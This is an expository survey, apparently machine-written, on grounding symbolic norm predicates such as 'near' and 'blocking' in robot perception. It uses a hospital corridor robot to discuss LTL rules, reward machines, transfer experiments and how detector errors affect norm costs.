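# Grounding symbolic norm predicates in perception and learned features

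## What a norm predicate is and why symbolic norms are expected to transfer

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Robots that work among people also have to follow such norms, and *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little) distinguishes two broad approaches to making them do so, implicit and explicit. In the implicit approach, the robot learns from the conduct of good teachers, typically by inferring a reward signal, and the norm exists only as a pattern in what it has learned. In the explicit approach, the norm is a formula, usually in a formal logic, which the robot can cite to justify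 an action.

A norm predicate is a yes-or-no property that a norm refers to, such as near(robot, person) or blocking(robot, doorway). The explicit approach, also called symbolic, writes norms as formulas containing such predicates but leaves open how to determine when they apply. To apply a formula for "do not block the doorway", a program must use the pixels and distances from cameras and laser range finders to compute whether the robot is blocking the doorway.

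### A corridor robot with two rules

Take a robot that carries linen and medicines along the corridors of a hospital. Its operators want it to go slowly whenever it is near a person, and they want it never to block a doorway. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for requirements of this sort, because its formulas describe sequences of situations. In LTL the two rules are:

G ( near(robot, person) → slow(robot) )

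G ¬ blocking(robot, doorway)

In words, the first norm is "always, if the robot is near a person, then the robot is slow", and the second is "always, the robot is not blocking a doorway".

LTL starts from propositions, each true or false at each time step, and combines them using the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if ... then" (→) and operators for time. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) takes "next" (X) and "until" (U) as the basic time operators and defines the others from them. "Eventually φ" (F φ) abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" (G φ) abbreviates "not eventually not φ". A formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence listing the propositions that are true at each step. Standard LTL uses infinite traces, but a delivery run ends, so the finite-trace variant (LTLf) used in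 *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) fits the robot better. In LTLf, "always" covers every step up to the last one.

Two features of these formulas matter for perception. First, a single bad step breaks either rule. If the robot passes a patient at full speed at step 40, nothing it does afterwards can make the formula true again. Second, plain LTL has no variables ranging over people, so near(robot, person) has to stand either for a separate proposition about each person or, as here, for "some person is near the robot". In the second case, its truth depends on everybody in the corridor, including the orderly behind the linen cart.

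### Rule, labelling function, detector

The rule is the logical formula that states the norm. Nothing in it mentions metres, lenses or door frames.

The labelling function is the true mapping from states of the environment to the predicates that hold in them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write it as L : S × A × S → 2^P, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and P the set of propositions. It takes the state before an action, the action and the state after it, and returns the set of propositions that hold for that transition. The hospital could set its labelling function for "near" and "slow" by definition, for example as "within 1.5 metres of any part of a person's body" and "below 0.5 metres per second". "Blocking" is harder to define this way, because whether a robot parked half across a door frame is blocking the doorway depends on who has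 to get through and on what the staff would call blocking.

The detector is the model, learned or hand-built, that estimates the labelling function from observations. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two strictly separate. The agent has no access to the labelling function and can only query the detector, which the paper calls an abstraction model. This model takes the history of observations as input instead of the state, and may return wrong or uncertain answers. It could be a pretrained neural network, a sensor or a rule of thumb written in code. In the paper's example, an autonomous car at an intersection must judge from noisy or obstructed sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing, what colour the light is and what other drivers intend.

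In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that machines could classify objects fairly well but could not recognize relations such as "this person in this role performs this action in this space". Vision-language models (VLMs), which answer text questions about images, are now ready-made candidates for recognizing these relations. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a system in which a VLM predicts at every step which propositions are true in the current image, and the paper treats the VLM as a noisy labelling function from the start.

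A nurse stands in the corridor 1.2 metres from the robot, half hidden by an open door, while the robot moves at 0.9 metres per second. By the hospital's definitions, the labelling function returns "near" but not "slow", so the robot is violating the first rule. However, the person detector misses the nurse, so "near" is missing from the labels it produces and the same formula detects no violation. The error is in the labels, and a better formula would not have helped. "Slow" is much easier to determine than "near", because the robot can measure its own speed from its wheels, while "near" depends on finding every person in view.

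Grounding a predicate symbol means connecting it to the observations in which it holds. The term goes back to a problem in the philosophy of mind. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only manipulates them by shape, and compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. He proposed tying elementary symbols to learned and innate feature detectors. He also warned that treating perception as a peripheral to plug into a finished symbol system badly underestimates how hard it is to pick out what the symbols refer to.

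### From the rule's verdict to a norm cost

A robot that merely knows it has broken a rule will not change its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error a policy (a way of choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible, designers can turn the verdict into a penalty:

r′ = r − λ · v

Here r is the task reward at a step, v is 1 if the robot violates the rule at that step and 0 otherwise, and the weight λ sets how much a violation counts against the task. The product λ · v is the norm cost. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) uses an objective of this form. It treats a norm as a function from an agent's history to 0 or 1 and subtracts a violation cost times that value from the ordinary reward. The agents are uncertain which norms are in force, so the full version also weights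 each cost by the agent's current belief in the norm.

Suppose that passing a person takes the robot four steps at full speed and eight at low speed, and that each step reduces its reward by 0.1 for lost time. Slowing down then reduces the reward by an extra 0.4, while speeding past produces four violations and a penalty of 4λ. A robot that maximises r′ will therefore slow down only if λ is above 0.1, however well it has learned the rule. Weights also settle conflicts between rules. If a visitor walks up to the robot while it is rolling through a doorway, slowing down to obey the first rule prolongs its breach of the second. Scheutz and Little describe an earlier method from Scheutz's group that gives every LTL norm a weight and, when norms are inconsistent, minimises the total weight of those the agent violates.

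The features that determine v can differ from those the robot uses for its own task. This separation is central to De Giacomo and colleagues' "restraining bolt", a component that holds the rule and gives the agent extra reward for complying instead of a penalty for violating it. In their example, a robot serving drinks at a party needs the locations of the drinks and the guests. A rule against serving alcohol to minors also requires the guests' ages. Only the bolt needs these, but someone still has to build the component that estimates them.

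Some norms also need memory, which reward machines provide. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, a small set of states joined by arrows. At each step it receives a label, the set of propositions that hold at that moment. It then follows the arrow whose condition the label satisfies and issues the reward or penalty attached to that arrow. The two corridor rules need only one state each, because each step can be judged on its own. A rule such as "after leaving an isolation room, disinfect before entering another ward" needs two states, "clean" and "contaminated", and entering a ward is penalized only in the "contaminated" state.

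### The transfer argument and its hidden premise

People who write norms in logic expect to reuse them. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, argue for this using institutions, which they define as sets of norms together with the roles, actions and artefacts the norms mention, such as buyer, pay and cash register. A separate grounding maps the roles to particular agents, the actions to behaviours those agents can perform, and the artefacts to physical objects in the setting. The same "store" institution can then regulate different physical marketplaces, each with its own grounding. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) gives the example of a football institution that can govern both a game between children and a game between robots.

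Applied to the corridor robot, which the operators now want to move to a second hospital, the argument runs as follows.

1. What the rule means depends on its formula and on the meaning of its predicates. It does not depend on pixels.
2. The second hospital wants the same norms as the first.
3. So the rule can move unchanged, and the engineers have only to supply the grounding: something in the new building that settles when "near", "slow" and "blocking" hold.

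The natural alternative to an explicit rule is a norm cost learned end to end by a network that maps camera images directly to a penalty. Such a network contains no explicit rule. It may have learned to penalise speed near people, or speed in corridors with pale green walls, because that is where the patients were during training. The transfer advantage is how much the robot gains in the new building by reusing the explicit rule instead of the learned cost.

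Getting from 3 to a robot that behaves well also requires the premise that the detectors are accurate in the new building. In their concluding remarks, Toro Icarte and colleagues say they assume that the event detectors work perfectly, which they call "unrealistic in many real world problems". They add that if a detector fails with some known probability, it is unclear what the next state of the reward machine should be. Li and colleagues have since built methods for that situation, but the assumption is still common. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, October 2026) says that most methods for learning reward machines presuppose a perfect labelling function, and calls this a key limitation.

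The premise is easier to overlook in other work. Tomic and colleagues assume that all their groundings are admissible, which requires, for example, that an agent in the role of buyer be able to do what buyers do. Their model includes positions and activities as state variables with given values. Pannacci and colleagues have their agent learn the grounding from raw observations, but they define transfer as a move to new tasks with identical perception complexity and dynamics, so an agent can meet their definition without ever encountering an unfamiliar building.

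The hidden premise does not defeat the argument, because the transfer advantage is relative to an end-to-end norm cost, which also takes pixels as input and may fail just as badly in the second hospital. With an explicit rule, an engineer can test the "near" detector on its own with a tape measure and, if it is poor, replace it without changing the formula. But the formula does not correct wrong labels, and errors in several predicates can add up. How much of the advantage remains is therefore an empirical question, and the answer should depend on what has changed between the two buildings.

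### Three kinds of shift

Machine learning has a standard way of sorting such changes. Write x for the robot's observation and y for whether the predicate holds.

In an appearance shift (covariate shift), the observations look different but the predicate means the same, so the distribution of x changes while the probability of y given x does not. The second hospital has dark, glossy floors and dims its lights at night. "Near" still means within 1.5 metres, but the person detector was trained on bright corridors with matt floors, so it may miss people in shadow or mistake reflections for people.

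In a frequency shift (prior shift), the predicate holds more or less often. The distribution of y changes, but the distribution of observations for each value of y stays the same. Suppose somebody was near the robot in one step out of twenty in the old building, and the new route passes a busy outpatient clinic, where somebody is near it in eight steps out of twenty. A detector that misses the same fraction of people as before will miss eight times as many per work shift, even though the detector and the look of the corridor haven't changed.

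In a meaning shift (concept shift), people apply the predicate word differently, so the probability of y given x changes. In the first hospital, staff said the robot was blocking a doorway only when nobody could get past. In the second hospital's rehabilitation ward, staff say it is blocking a doorway whenever a wheelchair can't get past. The same photograph can therefore have a different correct answer in each hospital.

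Appearance and frequency shifts can make the detector less accurate, but they don't change the labelling function, so correctly labelled images from the new building could plausibly fix both. A meaning shift changes the labelling function. The formula G ¬ blocking(robot, doorway) is unchanged at the second hospital, but it forbids more because "blocking" covers more cases there. A detector that perfectly reproduces the first hospital's usage will let the robot park where a wheelchair cannot pass. More images will not help if the people who label them keep to the old usage, so the engineers would have to ask the rehabilitation staff what they count as blocking.

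## Transfer experiments with given and with learned predicates

If the first hospital adds the disinfection rule for isolation rooms to the corridor robot's list, the robot has to follow an unfamiliar formula in a building it knows, which is transfer across rules. If the hospital instead sends the robot, with its two old rules, to the second building, the robot has to follow familiar formulas among unfamiliar floors, lamps and uniforms, which is transfer across appearances. An agent can be good at the first kind of transfer and poor at the second. Researchers have shown transfer across rules quite convincingly in simulation, mostly by giving the agent the true labels and more recently by letting it learn them from reward.

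### From a shop to a factory yard

In the experiments of Tomic and colleagues, a simulated robot called Robby shops for a pack of batteries. The "store" institution has three norms: the buyer must pick up the goods it came for and not another item, pay at the cash register, and pick up the goods before paying. During training, a program checks Robby's history and classifies each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. Robby earns a reward of 1 once all three norms are fulfilled, and loses 0.0001 for every step it takes.

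Robby senses its surroundings through seven rays extending from its centre rather than a camera. Each ray returns numbers that encode what it has hit and how far away that is. Further inputs indicate directly whether an object is near and whether Robby is holding one. The simulator supplies the nearness input, which is the same sort of predicate as near(robot, person). Picking up an item and paying for it each take a single step, so Robby only has to learn where to go and in what order to act.

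Tomic and colleagues trained two kinds of policy in a shop with 13 items. The standard policy received 162 numbers describing everything in the shop. The "abstract" policy received 39, which described whatever currently filled the roles named in the norms and indicated only that other objects existed. Each kind was trained ten times. The abstract policy came close to the best possible behaviour in nearly every run, while the standard policy did so in one.

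The experimenters then reused the abstract policy with other groundings. When they declared the drill to be the "goods", Robby fetched it and took it to the register without further training. They also moved the policy to a factory yard, where a robot called Forky has to lift a box off a conveyor belt and drop it at a container's hatch. "Buyer" now meant Forky, "goods" meant the box, "get goods" meant lift, and "pay" meant leave the box. Forky moves at half Robby's speed, the yard is bigger than the shop, and the boxes move and are sometimes absent. Using the shop policy without retraining, Forky found the box, lifted it and, in most episodes, got it to the hatch, though the paper gives no success rate. Another 200,000 steps of training in the yard brought no improvement, and the reward began to fall. A policy trained from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant in 4 million steps.

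This is an impressive result for reusing a policy, but it does not measure the transfer advantage of explicit norms, because the policy trained from scratch had the same norms and reward, and nobody trained a comparison policy without explicit norms.

The transfer also depended heavily on the grounding. Tomic and colleagues mapped "paying" to putting down a box, although no one in a factory would call it that. They chose this mapping by hand so that the order of actions in the shop would carry over to the yard, and they say that for now a human knowledge engineer has to decide whether a policy can be applied in a given domain. Forky also never had to recognise a box by its appearance, since its rays, like Robby's, returned coded objects.

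### Unseen formulas with true labels

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) tested transfer across rules on a larger scale. Their method, GenZ-LTL, translates an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that can also evaluate infinite sequences. It then uses the automaton's current state to derive a subgoal, with something to reach and a list of things to avoid. For "not green until blue", the subgoal is to reach a blue zone while avoiding green ones. During training, the agent practises random subgoals one at a time and treats the things to avoid as a hard constraint. It learns a separate estimate of the worst violation ahead, so a large reward cannot offset a violation.

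At test time the agent receives a formula it has never seen. At every step the program looks up which propositions are true and updates the automaton. When the automaton's state changes, the program gives the agent the next subgoal. The paper assumes a known labelling function, so the agent needs true labels while acting as well as during training.

The tests took place in two simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 by 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. In ZoneEnv, a robot steers continuously among randomly placed zones of four colours. Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four other methods, which differ mainly in the policy's input. LTL2Action encodes the formula itself, RAD-embeddings encodes a whole automaton, DeepLTL encodes a sequence of subgoals, and GCRL-LTL picks a sequence by a heuristic. Each figure below is an average over four formulas, with 5 training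 runs and 100 episodes per run for each formula.

| Method | LetterWorld, simpler formulas | LetterWorld, harder formulas | ZoneEnv, simpler formulas | ZoneEnv, harder formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |

GenZ-LTL performs almost as well on harder formulas because its policy receives subgoals, never a whole formula. A new rule changes the automaton, but the policy still gets the kind of subgoal it was trained on. DeepLTL, by contrast, was trained on sequences up to a certain length and did worse on longer ones.

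Some of the other test formulas are more like the corridor robot's doorway rule because they contain a permanent prohibition. One requires the robot to keep visiting blue and green zones and never enter a yellow or magenta one. Even with perfect labels, GenZ-LTL broke the prohibition in 7% of runs when episodes were ten times as long as those in training, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL.

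The robot in ZoneEnv also has an unusually helpful sensor, a lidar that measures distances along many beams and gives separate readings for each colour of zone. GenZ-LTL uses these readings to produce two sets of distances that don't depend on colour, one to whatever the robot should reach and one to the nearest thing it should avoid. The same policy can then handle colours it wasn't trained on, and the paper adds six of them.

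In the hospital, the equivalent would be a scanner that returns the distance to the nearest person in every direction and ignores linen carts. Such a scanner would already contain the person detector. The reduction also requires the sensors for different propositions to be identical up to a fixed transformation, such as a rotation. A range finder for one proposition and a camera that detects a warning lamp for another would not obviously meet this requirement. Guo and colleagues give a clearer example of failure, in which a robot with only "blue" sensors cannot learn to find green regions placed at random.

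Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, found that working through one subgoal at a time is a handicap on some tasks. They changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones vanish as soon as the robot enters a purple one. A robot that plans only for its current subgoal may then make a later one impossible. On the three tasks that most needed foresight, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49% to 65% of episodes, compared with 92% to 94% for the paper's own method, StructLTL.

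StructLTL gives the policy the whole sequence of conditions that leads through the automaton, each written as a short Boolean formula such as "a and not c". The policy focuses on the first condition but can take the later ones into account. Because it learns how "and", "or" and "not" change conditions, it can handle combinations that weren't in its training. In a simulated warehouse with crates, vases and three marked regions, Jackermeier and colleagues trained the agent on conjunctions of at most two propositions and tested it on conjunctions of three. StructLTL's success rates on the six test tasks ranged from 77% to 97%, and DeepLTL's from 4% to 78%.

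One of the warehouse tasks includes the rule that an agent that has picked up a crate must not put it down before reaching region B. StructLTL completed this task in 95% of episodes, DeepLTL in 67% and LTL2Action in 41%. A version of GenZ-LTL completed it in 6%, but without merging sensor readings, a technique that does not apply in the warehouse.

Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of StructLTL: like earlier approaches, it needs ground-truth access to the labelling function. They would like the agent to learn the labels from its sensors or get them from a large pretrained model. They also assume that the agent knows in advance which combinations of propositions can occur. Listing these combinations is easy for a warehouse they designed, but in a real building, combinations that nobody listed could occur.

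### Learning the predicates from reward

Pannacci and colleagues removed the labels. Their agent receives only images and a reward, and has to learn both a policy for many formulas and the detector, which they call a "grounder".

Their first environment is a 7 by 7 grid in which a pickaxe, an egg, an apple, a door and lava each occupy two cells. A proposition such as "egg" is true when the agent stands on a cell with an egg. The agent sees the grid as a 56 by 56 pixel image centred on itself. The objects move to new random cells at the start of every episode, because with a fixed layout the grounder could memorise one image per object.

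No one labels any image. The training signal reaches the grounder as follows.

1. The agent receives a formula, say "reach the egg, then the door", and acts. The environment pays +1 as soon as the events so far guarantee that the formula is true and −1 as soon as they rule it out, and in either case the episode ends. At all other steps it pays 0.
2. A program translates the formula into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has an output. Here the outputs are the three possible rewards, and the machine for the example has one state for "nothing yet", one for "egg reached" and one for "done".
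3. The grounder goes through the stored images of the episode and gives each possible symbol a probability in each image.
4. Because the symbols are uncertain, so is the state of the machine. The program therefore keeps a list of probabilities over the states and updates it after every image.
5. From this list it computes how probable each reward was at each step, and compares that with the rewards the agent actually received. The mismatch, measured by cross-entropy, is the grounder's loss. Training adjusts the grounder to reduce it and leaves the machine alone.

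The update in step 4 is

q_t = Σ_j p_t[j] · (q_{t−1} T_j)

where q_t holds the probabilities of the machine's states after step t, p_t[j] is the probability the grounder gives to symbol j in that step's image, and T_j is the table of moves the machine makes on reading symbol j.

Suppose the agent steps on an egg and later on a door. The grounder assigns a probability of 0.6 to "egg" for the image at the egg step, 0.5 to "door" for the image at the door step, and 1 to the cells in between being empty. The machine reaches "done" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The environment gave a reward of +1, so the loss at the last step is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Training raises both probabilities because raising either one lowers the loss.

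With a single formula, several wrong assignments of symbols to images may explain the rewards as well as the correct one does. Researchers call these reasoning shortcuts. To prevent them, Pannacci and colleagues train one grounder on 10,000 formulas, so a wrong assignment that fits one formula will probably conflict with another. They also store mainly episodes that ended in a reward or a penalty. The only other episodes they store are those where the grounder's labels implied that the formula was already settled, because the lack of a reward or penalty shows that those labels were wrong.

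The policy learns from the same episodes. At each step, the agent takes the grounder's most probable symbol, removes the part of the formula that this symbol satisfies, and chooses an action based on what remains. If the symbol is wrong, the agent may therefore pursue the wrong task.

This method gives the agent only a reward, not the labels, but the environment still needs the true labelling function to compute that reward. For the corridor robot, a person or another detector would have to judge after each run whether it had kept the rules. This is less work than labelling every image, but the judge must still be able to recognise a blocked doorway.

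### Returns on longer formulas

Pannacci and colleagues compared their agent with two others. The first is identical except that it receives the true labels, and they treat it as an upper bound. The second uses a method that Kuo, Katz and Barbu published in 2020, the only earlier one Pannacci and colleagues know of that learns to follow many formulas without being given the labels. As they describe it, the method trains a small recurrent network for every proposition and logical operator, and joins these networks into a tree that matches the structure of the formula. What it learns about eggs and doors stays inside the networks and it never outputs a label, so an engineer would have no separate egg detector to test.

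The experiments used two families of tasks. In ordered visits, the agent had to visit objects in one or more given sequences. In avoidance tasks, it also had to keep off one kind of object, such as lava, until it had finished. The grid agents trained on up to four sequences of up to five visits, and the hardest tests had sequences of 15 visits or 12 sequences at once. The avoidance tasks were shorter, with sequences of up to three visits in training and five in the test.

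The second environment, FlatWorld, is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones in random places. The test tasks were only slightly harder than the training tasks. For example, training used sequences of up to three visits, and testing used sequences of four.

The table gives the average total return over 5 training runs and 1,000 episodes per run. A completed task counts as 1, a violation as −1 and an unfinished episode as 0.

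| Tasks | Formulas | Learned labels | Kuo, Katz and Barbu | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered visits | as in training | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| | longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| | more sequences | 1.000 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
| Grid, avoidance | as in training | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| | longer sequences | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| | more sequences | 0.962 | −0.012 | 0.964 |
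| FlatWorld, ordered visits | as in training | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| | longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| | more sequences | 0.930 | 0.138 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | as in training | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| | longer sequences | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| | more sequences | −0.185 | −0.299 | −0.152 |

On the grid, the grounder learned the labels quickly, reaching its final accuracy within a million frames, about 5% of a training run. It learned faster on avoidance tasks, where stepping on the forbidden object produces an immediate penalty. All the agents did poorly on the longer avoidance tasks. Even the agent with true labels scored only 0.745, slightly less than the agent with learned labels, so the policy must have been the weak point.

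The older method did much worse. It failed to transfer on ordered visits in the grid, where it learned the training tasks fairly well but fell to 0.430 on longer sequences. On avoidance tasks it never learned the training formulas, so those results do not test transfer. Pannacci and colleagues point out that their formulas are much longer than those in the 2020 paper, so the comparison does not show that the older method fails on short ones.

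### "Close enough" in FlatWorld

On FlatWorld's ordered visits, the grounder's accuracy rose above 95% but never reached 100%. Pannacci and colleagues explain that it is harder there to tell whether the agent is close enough to a zone for the zone's proposition to be true. An agent just outside a zone's boundary looks almost the same as one just inside it, whereas on the grid the agent is either on the egg's cell or not. The corridor robot has the same difficulty with "near", which becomes true at 1.5 metres, although the scene looks much the same at 1.6.

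The ordered-visit tasks in the table contain no prohibitions, so an agent can fail only by not finishing, and the return equals the success rate. With more sequences than in training, the agent with true labels failed in 1.7% of episodes and the agent with learned labels in 7.0%. With longer sequences, the failure rates were 0.2% and 0.9%. Grounding errors are the most likely cause of the difference, although learning labels and policy together may also produce a somewhat worse policy.

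An accuracy of 95% is also hard to interpret without knowing where the errors fall. Images in which the agent is far from every zone are easy to classify, so a detector can be right on many of them while doing badly at zone boundaries. Errors there matter because crossing a boundary changes whether the proposition is true, and therefore how the rule applies.

The avoidance tasks would have been the more relevant test for norms, since both of the corridor robot's rules are prohibitions. But no agent learned them in FlatWorld, not even the one with true labels, whose return on the training formulas was 0.002. The grounder passed 95% accuracy on these tasks too, but without a working policy it is impossible to tell whether that would have been enough. The evidence that learned labels can support a prohibition therefore comes from the grid, where every position is either on the lava or off it,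 with no borderline cases.

The experiments also leave out overlapping predicates. Pannacci and colleagues assume that only one proposition holds at a time, and they kept the zones in FlatWorld apart to ensure this. They correctly note that the assumption loses no generality in principle, because each combination of propositions can be treated as its own symbol. But the number of symbols doubles with each added predicate, so "near", "slow" and "blocking" would need 8 symbols and ten predicates would need 1,024. Many of these would be too rare in training for a grounder to learn from a reward at the end of an episode.

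### New rules, old appearances

Pannacci and colleagues kept perception and dynamics unchanged throughout, as their definition of transfer requires. The objects changed places in every episode, but an egg looked the same in testing as in training. The grounder does not take the formula as input, so a new formula may require a longer path, with more chances for a mistake, but it does not make an egg harder to recognise. The returns on unseen formulas are therefore good evidence of transfer to new rules, but almost no evidence of transfer to new appearances.

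The three experiments with given labels can't fill the gap, because an agent that receives true labels has no detector that could fail when appearances change. Guo and colleagues did vary the surroundings, by making the zones in ZoneEnv larger or smaller and changing how many there were of each colour. This is close to a frequency shift, since a robot on the same path would be in a forbidden zone more often. Every method did worse as the zones grew or multiplied, though GenZ-LTL still did best. The labels were exact throughout, so the whole loss came from steering through tighter spaces. If a robot breaks more rules in a more crowded hospital, its detectors may likewise be working correctly.

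None of the four experiments includes a norm cost learned end to end. Kuo, Katz and Barbu's method comes closest because it has no separate detector, but it receives the formula and learns from the same task reward as the others. It was also trained and tested on the same kind of images.

A direct test would train two corridor robots in the bright building, one with explicit rules and a learned detector, the other with a penalty network that has learned from the same examples of violations. Each robot would then run under the old rules and a new one, in both the bright building and the dim one. The penalty network cannot follow the new rule, because it has seen no examples for it. It is unclear how the two robots would compare under the old rules in the dim building. If the detector misses people in shadow as often as the penalty network does, the explicit rules bring no gain there, however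 well they transfer to new formulas.

The robot with explicit rules might recover by retraining its detector from reward, as Pannacci and colleagues do. But someone in the second hospital would have to tell it after each run whether it had followed the rules.

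## How detector errors pass through a rule

Engineers usually measure a detector's accuracy image by image, but a rule such as G ¬ blocking(robot, doorway) is true or false of a whole delivery run. A detector that is wrong on 1% of images may lead to the wrong verdict on about 1% of runs or on most of them, depending on how its errors are spread across runs. The figures below for the corridor robot are calculated for illustration, not measured.

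### From wrong labels to wrong verdicts

Each run has a true trace and a detected trace, which consists of the labels the detectors report. If the two traces match at every step, they must agree about the rule, because the formula depends on nothing else. A disagreement therefore requires at least one wrong label, which gives

P(the traces disagree about the rule) ≤ P(at least one wrong label) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

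Here T is the number of steps, and ε_t is the chance that the label at step t is wrong about at least one predicate in the rule. The last step of the derivation uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The bound holds for any formula, whether or not the errors are independent.

The union bound can be very loose. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018), a paper on proving how often programs fail, gives an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins. The chance of not getting two heads is 0.75, but the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For the corridor robot, an error rate of 1% over 200 steps gives a bound of 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee with this bound that at most 5% of runs get a wrong verdict, the error rate would have to be at most one in 4,000 steps.

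The sum uses the chances of detector error in the new building, at the steps the robot reaches under its own policy. The detector's test score is an average over other images, perhaps of bright corridors photographed from the middle of the floor. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) accepts a model's average error rate as a basis for system-level guarantees only on the assumption that perception failures are uncorrelated with failures of other components. That assumption could fail in a dim corridor, where the robot might miss a person and misjudge its own position at the same time.

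The bound also doesn't account for how much damage each error does. Under the two corridor rules, a wrong label changes only the penalty for its own step. Under the disinfection rule, if the detector misses the robot leaving an isolation room, the reward machine stays in "clean" and later ward entries go unpenalised. Li and colleagues point out this weakness in methods that feed detected labels straight into a reward machine. With an error rate of 0.1% per step over 200 steps, the expected number of wrong labels is only 0.2. But if the effect of every error lasted until the end of the run, the machine would be in the wrong state for about 20 steps on average.

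Another way to handle errors is to assume a limit on their number. Given a known limit of k wrong steps, *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) considers every trace that differs from the observed one in at most k steps. For an "always" rule and k = 1, a run with two detected violations must contain at least one real violation, while a run with none detected might still contain one.

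### One bad step in two hundred

Suppose the robot never blocks a doorway during a run of 200 steps, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per step. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run without one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the detector flags about 87% of clean runs. If each run has either no errors or 200, it flags 1%. In practice, the rate is likely to be somewhere in between. If a reflection fools the detector for 20 steps at a time, a run contains ten independent chances of error, and the detector flags about 10% of clean runs.

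All three cases average two false alarms per run, so a robot that learns from a penalty at each step faces the same average norm cost, although repeated errors make that cost vary more. A supervisor who reviews every flagged run would notice a large difference between the cases. Li and colleagues show that errors from repeated queries of the same model are correlated, and controlled experiments can measure how this correlation affects learning.

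At a given error rate, detector errors that persist across steps cause false alarms in fewer clean runs but make violations easier to miss. Suppose the robot passes a nurse at full speed for four steps, and the "near" detector misses people in 5% of steps. If the misses are independent, it misses the whole violation about six times in a million. If the cause persists, because the nurse is standing behind an open door, it misses the violation 5% of the time.

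Whether a false positive or a false negative hides a violation depends on the predicate's position in the formula. Failing to detect "near" hides a violation of the speed rule, but so does wrongly reporting "slow". If a rule requires the robot to eventually disinfect itself, a single false report of disinfection is enough to hide a violation. The terms "false alarm", for a compliant step that the detectors make look like a violation, and "missed violation", for the reverse, are therefore clearer.

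### How errors change the norm cost

Let a be the false-alarm rate and m the share of violating steps that the detectors miss. The robot's average penalty is then λ(1 − m) instead of λ for a violating step, and λa instead of zero for a compliant step. The difference between the two penalties, which is the robot's incentive to comply, shrinks from λ to λ(1 − a − m).

With perfect labels, any λ above 0.1 makes the corridor robot slow down near a person. If the detectors miss 20% of violations, λ has to be above 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. False alarms limit how far λ can be raised to make up for missed violations. Suppose the time lost by slowing down counts as a penalty of 0.4 on an empty stretch of corridor, as it does near a person, and the detector reports a nonexistent person in 5% of steps. Four steps at full speed then bring an average undeserved penalty of 4 × 0.05λ = 0.2λ. Once λ exceeds 2, this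 is more than 0.4, and the robot does better by slowing down in empty corridors.

Any weight between 0.125 and 2 gives the intended behaviour, provided the errors are random and the robot can otherwise tell an empty corridor from an occupied one. The range narrows as either error rate rises. It disappears when a + m reaches 1, because the detectors are then equally likely to report a violation whether or not there is one.

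If engineers know the error rates, they can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) derives a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. Applied to a norm cost, the formula replaces the detected violation v̂ (0 or 1) with (v̂ − a)/(1 − a − m). The correction makes the reward noisier, and the paper's upper bound on the number of samples needed for learning grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − m)², or about 1.8 with the rates above. The formula assumes that the rates are the same in every state, which is false if, for example, the detector makes more errors when a door is half open. Wang and colleagues also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, without any assumption about how rewards are corrupted, every agent can go wrong.

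Detector errors can also directly affect a robot's movements, without any learning. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) considers a car that must stop just before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is standing there and must not stop there otherwise. At every step, the perception system labels the scene "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the controller treats the label as correct. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each label for each true scene. Badithela and colleagues use these probabilities to build a Markov chain, a model of how likely the car is to move from each state to the next, and then use a standard program to compute the probability that the car satisfies a rule.

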